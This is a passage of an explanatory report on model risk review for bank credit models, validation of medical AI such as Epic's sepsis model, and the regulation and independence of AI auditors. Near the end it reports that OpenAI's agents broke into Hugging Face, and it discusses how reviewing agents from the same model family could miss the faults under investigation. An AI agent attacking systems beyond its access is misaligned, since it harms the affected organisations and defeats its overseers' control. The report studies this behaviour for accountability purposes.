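|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Safest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.133 |

The usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for an investigation, and anything higher is a major shift. At 0.13, someone should find out what changed. The bank may have begun advertising to younger people, or a supplier may have started sending monthly incomes where the model expects annual ones. The change in advertising might need only closer monitoring, but the income error means the bank is refusing people by mistake.

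The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. With four bands, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.15 if there were 40 applicants in each period, and about 0.001 if there were 5,000. The index also can't detect a change in how borrowers behave. If interest rates double, the same kinds of people may apply and get the same scores, so the PSI stays near zero while defaults climb.

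### Effective challenge

These calculations are of little use if nobody acts on them. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, reviewers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. A junior analyst without that standing may find a serious error in a credit model but fail to persuade the head of lending to fix it.

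JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how model review can fail. The bank's investment office had a new model for estimating how much its trades could lose in a day. According to the bank's 2013 report, a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as intended, which probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The bank's model review group required only limited back-testing, and the investment office wanted approval quickly. The trades lost more than $6 billion, although the faulty model was only one of the causes.

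An outsider can check the records for signs of effective challenge, such as models that reviewers rejected, delayed or restricted. It also helps to know who sets the reviewers' pay. E-23 requires the review to be independent of development, but the reviewers can be the bank's own staff. The US guidance puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. That flexibility suits a small bank with few modellers, but reviewers will find it harder to object to a model their manager is waiting to launch.

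### The rules in the four jurisdictions

The US guidance, known as SR 26-2, replaced the better-known SR 11-7 of 2011 on April 17, 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | AI models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2, since April 2026 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Covered, except generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable |
| Canada: E-23, from May 1, 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Covered | Supervisory expectations |
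| UK: SS1/23, since May 2024 | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approved internal capital models | Covered | Supervisory expectations |
| EU: capital rules and the AI Act | Banks using internal capital models; providers and users of credit-scoring AI | Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk | Binding law |

The American regulators say that failing to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor management of models. An examiner who finds that a bank never back-tested its credit model would therefore have to show that this was unsafe, which is easier after the bank has lost money. The argument for the lighter approach is that banks differ and shouldn't spend the same effort on every model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller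 of the Currency, which supervises national banks, notes that the old guidance never required small banks to validate their models every year. The bulletin also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

State examiners may still question smaller American banks about their AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when reviewing AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

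Canada is moving in the opposite direction. According to Austin and Ariganello's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management* (2026), the existing guideline, from 2017, applies only to deposit-taking institutions. The new one adds insurers and defines a model so broadly that a bank would have to record even the job-ranking tool, unless its risk was negligible. Institutions wanted three years to prepare, the regulator reports in its *Guideline E-23* letter answering comments on the draft, but they got less than two.

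The British rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The five principles in its *SS1/23* (2023) cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development, independent validation and ways of limiting the remaining risk. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework. The definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, such as software that recommends products to customers. The PRA planned to cover all banks but narrowed the scope while it decided which smaller banks would get simpler rules.

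The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), an April update, made two modest changes. It clarified that a bank doesn't have to meet the SS1/23 expectations until 12 months after the PRA approves its first internal capital model. Banks with approved models must now judge their stress-test models, which estimate losses in a severe downturn, against SS1/23 instead of a separate set of principles.

In the EU, banks that calculate capital with their own models must regularly compare predicted and actual default rates for each grade of borrower, and explain results outside the expected range. The AI Act adds duties from December 2027 for systems that score individuals' creditworthiness, though not for fraud detection or loans to companies. A bank that builds its own scoring model becomes the provider and carries out the internal conformity check. It can meet most of the Act's quality management duties through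 its existing governance rules, and keep the documents and logs in its banking files. Financial supervisors normally enforce the Act for banks, so the same authority can examine whether a model predicts defaults and whether its training data was representative.

### Models that the bank can't inspect

Many banks buy their credit scores from vendors that keep their code and training data secret. All three banking regulators still hold the bank responsible, though they differ on how much it has to know. The PRA accepts in *PS6/23* (2023) that vendors needn't disclose proprietary information, but it expects enough documentation for the bank to validate its own use of the model. OSFI declined to make any allowance for vendors that refuse to share documents. It also declined to give banks a grace period for validating vendors' updates, though a bank's policy may allow limited use before validation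 is complete. US regulators proposed new guidance on outside suppliers in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

A bank can learn a lot about a vendor's model without seeing the code. It can back-test the model's score on its own borrowers and calculate the population stability index (PSI) every month. It can also build a simple model as a benchmark. If the two models disagree about 600 of 10,000 past applicants, a reviewer can read a sample of those files to see which model assessed the applicants more accurately. Benchmarking also works for an opaque model built in-house, and the US guidance accepts it where examining a model's theory is impractical. If the complex model predicts defaults barely better than the simple one, the bank should probably use the simple one.

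None of this shows whether a vendor plans to change the model, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available long enough to compare it with the new one.

### Language models

In the US, SR 26-2 covers a formula with a dozen variables that scores loan applicants, but not a large language model that summarises their bank statements for a loan officer. The regulators excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these tools.

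Until regulators write guidance for large language models, examiners and banks lack a common standard for some of the least understood tools in use. The exclusion is reasonable in that validators traditionally ask how a model's inputs produce its outputs, and nobody can fully answer that for a large language model. At roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025, several participants from regulated firms argued that this kind of validation couldn't last as such systems spread, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. That is a reason to write different guidance for language models rather than leave them out.

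The OCC partly closed the gap on November 4, when it published a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure and its freedom to act, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal memos. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it shows them what examiners may ask. Examiners had already started to raise AI in routine inspections by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

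Canada and the UK have no such exclusion. OSFI's principles don't vary with the type of algorithm, although a bank can give a low risk rating to a harmless use such as drafting marketing emails. To test the tool that summarises bank statements, a reviewer could run it on 400 past applications and compare each summary with the original. If 12 summaries left out overtime pay, the error rate would be 3%, and the reviewer would check whether any of those applicants would have been refused a loan because of the omission.

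### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give people they refuse the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in a circular that these reasons must also reflect the factors the lender actually scored (CFPB 2023). According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), a bank that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would have to identify, for example, the type of shop, because "purchasing history" is too vague.

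An earlier circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), stated that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse decisions even when their algorithms are too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the underlying statute and regulation still require specific reasons.

Even a simple scorecard can yield more than one honest answer. Suppose it gives points for three factors, and an applicant falls short of the pass mark:

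| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| Current debts | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The applicant loses the most points on payment history when compared with all applicants, but on her debts when compared with those who just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison. The second is probably more useful to her, since it shows what separated her from people who got the loan. A neural network doesn't give each factor separate points, so the lender has to estimate the factors' effects and then check that the explanation matches the model.

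European courts have allowed less secrecy. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender relies heavily. In 2025 it ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

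### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can often build many models that predict defaults about equally well but approve different people. Suppose a bank's current model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70, and 2% of its borrowers default. The bank tries 200 variations and finds one that approves 59% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80, with a default rate of 2.05%. On 5,000 loans, the change would add two or three defaults, so few banks could credibly claim that they needed the first model.

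When a bank compares 200 models on one set of data, the best score is partly due to luck, so the bank has to test the chosen model again on new applicants. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages, so for other loans the bank has to rely on error-prone guesses from names and addresses. Some lawyers also worry that choosing a model because of its effect on racial groups could itself count as discrimination.

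The federal incentive to search has weakened. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB removed the test effective July 21, 2026, and had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The National Urban League, a civil rights group, sued on October 29 with a Massachusetts housing and development association to overturn the change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's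 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Lenders still have reasons to test their models for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact, and that it had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by scoring applicants partly on the average default rate at their college.

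### Bias testing in insurance

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or models built on that data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or other traits. Under a regulation in force since November 2023, life insurers that use this data must have a governance framework, test for unfair discrimination, and document their methods, results and any corrections. The state extended the regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025.

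The insurer does the testing itself or chooses someone to do it, so this isn't an independent audit like New York City's. The regulation also leaves the choice of test largely to the insurer. In 2023 the state drafted a more exact test for life insurance, which shows how difficult it is to prescribe one. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then investigate further if approval rates differed by five percentage points or more, or premiums by 5% or more. But wrong guesses can hide a gap, as they can in hiring audits. If they halved a real gap of eight points in approval rates, the insurer would measure four and the draft wouldn't require it to investigate further.

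## Reviewing medical AI

Reviewers need good evidence that a diagnostic model works before doctors start to rely on it, because a hospital may otherwise discover a fault only when patients get the wrong treatment. In the United States, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom, someone other than the manufacturer has to review the riskier kinds of diagnostic software before sale. Hospitals still need to run their own checks, because the same model can work well at one site and badly at another.

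### From intended use to a fair test

The reviewer starts with the software's intended use, meaning what it detects, in which patients, and what staff do with the result. Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. If the software misses a case, the radiologist still sees the X-ray, but later. If a hospital instead used the software to decide which X-rays nobody needed to read, a miss could kill someone, so the hospital would need much stronger evidence.

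The reviewer then needs a reference diagnosis for each test patient, to be treated as the correct answer. Three radiologists might read each X-ray without seeing the software's output, with a CT scan to settle disagreements. Old reports or billing codes are cheaper, but they contain mistakes, and software that had learned to repeat those mistakes would look accurate.

None of the test patients should appear in the training data. The developer has to separate the data by patient, not by image, because two X-rays of one person look alike. Some test patients should also come from hospitals that supplied no training data.

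Even then, a model can take a shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. A model that learned to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs would do well on patients already being treated but badly on the untreated patients it is meant to help. A reviewer can check for this by testing the model separately on X-rays without drains.

### What the accuracy figures mean

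Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. If the software finds 90 of 100 true cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. It could therefore be missing anywhere from one case in 17 to one in six.

The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. If ten of the 100 patients were over 80 and the software found nine of them, the interval for that age group would be about 60% to 98%. A reviewer should report the results and number of cases for each patient group and each hospital, and shouldn't use results from ten people to claim that the software is equally accurate for everyone.

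High sensitivity and specificity don't guarantee that most alarms are right. Suppose both are 90% and the hospital tests 10,000 patients, of whom 2% are ill. The software flags 180 of the 200 ill patients, but also 980 of the 9,800 healthy ones. Only 180 of its 1,160 alarms are correct, or about 16%. The result depends heavily on how common the illness is:

| Share of patients who are ill | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
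|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Developers often test on a sample in which about half the patients are ill, because collecting 100 cases of an illness that affects 2% of patients would otherwise take about 5,000 patients. This is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but it overstates the share of alarms that will be correct in a hospital where the illness is rarer. If 90% of alarms are correct in the test sample, only about 16% would be correct where 2% of patients are ill, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

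### Clinicians and monitoring

Accurate software can still fail to help if doctors ignore it or trust it too much. Reviewers can test whether it changes radiologists' accuracy and speed by having them read the same X-rays with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they don't remember the images. To learn whether patients recover sooner or fewer of them die, researchers usually need a trial that randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the software.

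After release, the hospital should keep comparing the software's output with confirmed diagnoses. The drift measures that banks use can reveal a change in the patients or the data, such as a new X-ray machine that produces brighter images. Staff also need to check a random sample of the X-rays that the software didn't flag, to find cases it missed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model in 2018 to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before an outside study in 2021 found that it performed poorly.

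Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 with sepsis. Its AUROC, which measures how well its scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, about one for every 38 patients flagged.

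The main fault was in the reference diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, and it could use their antibiotic orders as clues. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model did no better than chance when given only data from before any tests or treatment.

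Epic disputed the 2021 findings and argued that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss even more cases. It wouldn't have raised the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The Michigan result wasn't unusual either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

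Epic released a new version in 2022, and its results are considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores produced after a clinician had begun to suspect sepsis. They found no sign that the model's performance varied much with a patient's age, sex, race or ethnicity.

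The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses. Even at the right threshold, staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alarms to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the study left out the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan that began in that period.

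The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured performance also depends on whether researchers count each patient once or each score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the new version has an AUROC of 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by score. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to respond to a single alarm.

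Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their reference diagnosis still depended on doctors, because it required orders for antibiotics and a culture. So patients whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as cases. The study also wasn't designed to test whether the model saved lives.

### How well authorised devices are tested

Few manufacturers of authorised AI devices have published evidence of that kind either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial. The main outcome was a measure such as diagnostic accuracy in 28 of those trials and a benefit to patients, such as survival, in three. Only nine reported any results by patient group.

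The true number of trials is probably higher, because the count includes only those with a link on the FDA's summary pages. Demanding a survival trial for software that sharpens an image would be excessive. The evidence should match the manufacturer's claims, so a company that promises earlier treatment should have to show that its device leads to it.

Many AI medical devices lack public evidence of a clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024. The public record showed that 505 had such a study and 218 did not. It lacked this information for the other 180. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study and 7.8% of those without one.

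That is a weaker argument for clinical studies than it seems, because devices with their own hardware were also recalled far more often than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with missing study information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

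### Approving changes in advance

A regulator normally approves one version of a device. If the company retrains the model on data from new patients, the test results behind that approval may no longer apply. A full review of every update would be slow, and hospitals would meanwhile keep using a version the company knows how to improve. But if the company could update the model freely, the original approval would soon be a poor guide to the version in use.

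In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes its future changes when it first applies, and the regulator approves them along with the device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should include the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

For the X-ray software, the plan might allow the company to retrain the model twice a year on images from new brands of scanner. The company could release an update only if sensitivity stayed above 88% and specificity above 90% on patients whose data it had never used before. It could not use the plan to make the software diagnose pneumonia, which would be a new intended use and need a new application.

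The tests in the plan should assess each patient group separately. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 800 in adults under 75 and 200 in older people, and the old version finds 90% in each group. The update finds 95% of the cases in the younger group but only 80% in the older group. Overall sensitivity rises to 92%, but the software misses twice as many of the older patients. Hospitals also need to know when an update arrives so that they can repeat their own checks.

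### Who reviews, and on what evidence

| Jurisdiction | Who reviews before sale | Main evidence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA, or an accredited outside reviewer for some devices | Usually similarity to an existing device; safety and effectiveness data for new kinds | Approved change plan, or a new submission for significant changes |
| European Union | A notified body, except for some low-risk devices | Clinical evaluation, technical documents and quality management; AI Act requirements from August 2028 | The notified body assesses significant changes |
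| Canada | Health Canada, for all but the lowest risk class | Safety and effectiveness; machine-learning practices; differences between patient groups | Approved change plan, or a licence amendment |
| United Kingdom | An approved body designated by the regulator, except for low-risk devices | Clinical evidence and technical documents | The approved body assesses significant changes |

Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This saves time when the older device is well tested. But Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the older device may also have been cleared by comparison with another.

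In the EU, AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body count as high-risk under the AI Act. Industry groups wanted manufacturers to follow only the medical-device rules, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers rejected this in the Digital Omnibus. Manufacturers will have to meet both sets of rules in one combined assessment.

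Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, doubts that its members will be ready by August 2028. They may need a new designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB expects that process to start only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years for both approving the notified bodies and assessing the devices. The AI Act's exemption for changes foreseen in the first assessment could work much like a change control plan.

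Health Canada published its guidance on machine-learning devices in February 2025, according to Smart & Biggar's *Medical devices updates*. Mondaq's *Pre-market considerations for machine learning-enabled medical devices* explains that manufacturers must describe how they followed good machine-learning practice. Health Canada's *Draft guidance* also allows conditions on a device's licence, which could require the manufacturer to keep collecting evidence after sale.

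The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has agreed five principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles include limiting a plan's scope and basing it on risk, according to AgencyIQ's *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer “guiding principles”*. In September 2026, an independent commission recommended that the MHRA get stronger enforcement powers and monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). The government has promised a formal response.

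### Generative AI

Software that drafts a radiology report is harder to test than software that flags a collapsed lung, because it can word the same finding in many ways, leave out something important or invent a detail. By the time the FDA asked for advice on the subject in August 2026, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, MedTech Dive reports.

The FDA's discussion paper suggests grading generative AI medical devices by how much they do on their own and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* says testing would resemble a doctor's training, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical use. Developers of the underlying language models could give the FDA confidential information for device makers to rely on. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion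 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as medical devices. The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, so binding expectations could be years away.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It is already piloting something similar by letting some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce evidence that no laboratory test would, but only if someone checks what happened to the patients. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors don't always keep their products working well after sale.

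The other three jurisdictions have no separate approval route for generative AI. In the EU, a chatbot intended to diagnose patients needs the same kind of assessment as other diagnostic software. Health Canada's guidance covers machine learning in general, including generative models. In the UK, the commission proposed authorising new AI models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and its maker would get fuller authorisation only after showing that it was safe in practice.

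## Who may audit AI, what skills they need, and whether audits change anything

No government in the EU, the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom licenses AI auditors as a profession, so anyone can offer to audit an employer's ranking tool. EU governments do approve the notified bodies that check medical devices. California will require some AI auditors to register from 2029. Until then, customers must judge for themselves whether an auditor can find faults and is free to report them.

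### A team for the ranking tool

Suppose the employer's records show that the tool advanced 30% of men and 23% of women. A statistician can judge whether chance explains the gap and how many more records the team needs. But statisticians usually work from a file somebody else extracted. A data engineer might find that the file lists people who applied twice as two applicants, or omits everyone whose résumé the software couldn't read. A software engineer can then change one input at a time to look for the cause of the gap.

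The team's lawyer identifies the groups and outcomes that the law covers, checks that the auditors may use the applicants' data, and warns the employer that plaintiffs may be able to get the report. A former recruiter knows about practices that aren't in the files. For example, recruiters might open only the first 50 applications, in which case the real cutoff could be far above the official 70.

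The team also needs someone with auditing experience, which even an excellent engineer may lack. That person decides what evidence would settle each question, draws the samples, keeps the working papers, and notices when colleagues have accepted a manager's word for something they could have checked.

Rejected applicants can reveal faults that the rest of the team wouldn't think to look for. For example, if the application form times out for people who use screen readers, they never get a score, so no comparison of scores will include them. The team should talk to applicants before it writes the criteria, while it can still add a test.

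One person can often fill two or three of these roles. Even so, three people working 20 days each at $1,000 a day would cost $60,000. A provider can spread that cost over hundreds of customers, but a small employer can't. An audit of a general-purpose model may also need virologists or security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a lack of in-house expertise as one reason for developers to bring in outsiders.

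### Certificates and the British skills framework

Existing certificates test only some of these skills. PECB's certificate prepares people to audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, so a holder may never have calculated a selection rate. In 2025 ISACA, an association of technology auditors, launched an AI certificate with a multiple-choice exam for people who already have an auditing qualification. ForHumanity certifies people to apply its own audit rules. Each of these certificates is reasonable evidence that the holder knows the procedures and vocabulary. A more demanding exam would give candidates a system's logs containing planted faults and count how many they found.

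The UK's skills and competencies framework is meant to define what AI assurance professionals should be able to do, but employers can't use it yet. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium writing it will consider existing frameworks in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, and how people can move into AI assurance from other fields. techUK explains that the framework will describe good practice for different roles. This suits team audits better than a profile of one ideal auditor would. ICAEW reports that the government will also use the framework to assess available courses.

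None of those three fields normally teaches people how to find and interview rejected job applicants. The consortium's members include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society and may press for that skill. BCS also expects a professional register to be the likely way to show who follows the planned code of ethics. BCS deputy president Emma Logan argued in September that the AI industry needs to "professionalise" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

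### California's register of auditors

On September 9, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). From January 1, 2029, under the first law, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with California law.

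The ban covers fewer audits than some summaries suggest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from an advocacy group, describes it as applying to AI audits in general. The ban would cover an audit of whether a frontier developer's procedures comply with SB 53, and probably an audit of how an employer keeps its automated hiring data for the four years California requires. It wouldn't cover a bias audit for New York City, because that audit concerns another jurisdiction's law and measures results rather than controls. A journalist who tests a public chatbot wouldn't need to register either.

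It is unclear whether the ban applies to a company's own staff. The ban covers any "person" who conducts a covered audit, but the law defines AI auditors as those who work on behalf of a third party.

To register, auditors must list the laws they audit under and any certificates they hold, and submit a description of their procedures. They don't have to pass an exam or meet any minimum qualification, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The people assigned to an audit must have the necessary skills as a team, so each member can have different expertise. Their report goes to the client and need not be published, but it must disclose any important gaps in the evidence or access. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on reports and independence.

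### Verification organisations in California and Virginia

The second California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status for some auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation by January 1, 2028. The enacted text sets no date for designating these organisations, although California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the sponsor's website, describes the 2028 date as a deadline for certifying them.

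Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still want to, because an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Designated organisations can charge market rates, but their fee can't depend on the audit's result. They must also report every year on their methods and on changes in funding that affect their independence.

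Virginia has only ordered a study. An earlier version of its bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have required verifiers to hold a state licence. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that there was no clear evidence that mandatory verification would protect consumers or the public. The enacted text, in the Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verifiers is feasible, and to look at licensing only if it recommends a framework. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026. The study's budget is $25,000, according to the Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

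The Virginia study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so it probably wouldn't cover a ranking tool that rejects too many women.

### What OpenAI's free credits paid for

An auditor that takes no fee from a company can still depend on it for resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, about the price of an entire audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

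According to the California State Senate item, the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in a family share a blind spot, the reviewing agents could miss what the investigators most need to find. The investigators could check for this by also using a different developer's model or having a person read a random sample of the transcripts.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Cooperation also helped the investigation, as OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

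The third investigator came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that is less dependent on developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood writes that the organisation could survive even if developers refused to work with it.

### What accountants learned from Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing much more than the audit fee if it challenged the accounts. Andersen approved them even though a fraud could ruin the firm, perhaps because the partners who handled Enron worried more about losing a valuable client than about that remote threat.

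Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. California's rules for AI auditors are looser on nearly every point:

| Safeguard | Auditors of US listed companies | Registered AI auditors in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The company, with no rule on who decides |
| Selling the client other services | The law bans most kinds | Allowed unless likely to impair independence; auditors can't audit their own work |
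| Taking a job with the client | One-year wait for senior financial posts | No job talks during the audit, but no wait afterwards |
| Rotation | A new lead partner every five years | None |
| Outside inspection | A public board inspects audit firms regularly | The state may investigate complaints |

The final version of AB 1405 bars people from auditing a company's work if they had a major part in it during the previous 12 months, and the state can add stricter rules later. An earlier draft would instead have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a client.

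Many financial audits are weak despite the accounting profession's safeguards. In 2023, US inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion. The inspectors pick risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. There is no comparable figure for AI audits because nobody regularly inspects them.

### Paying auditors another way

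The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

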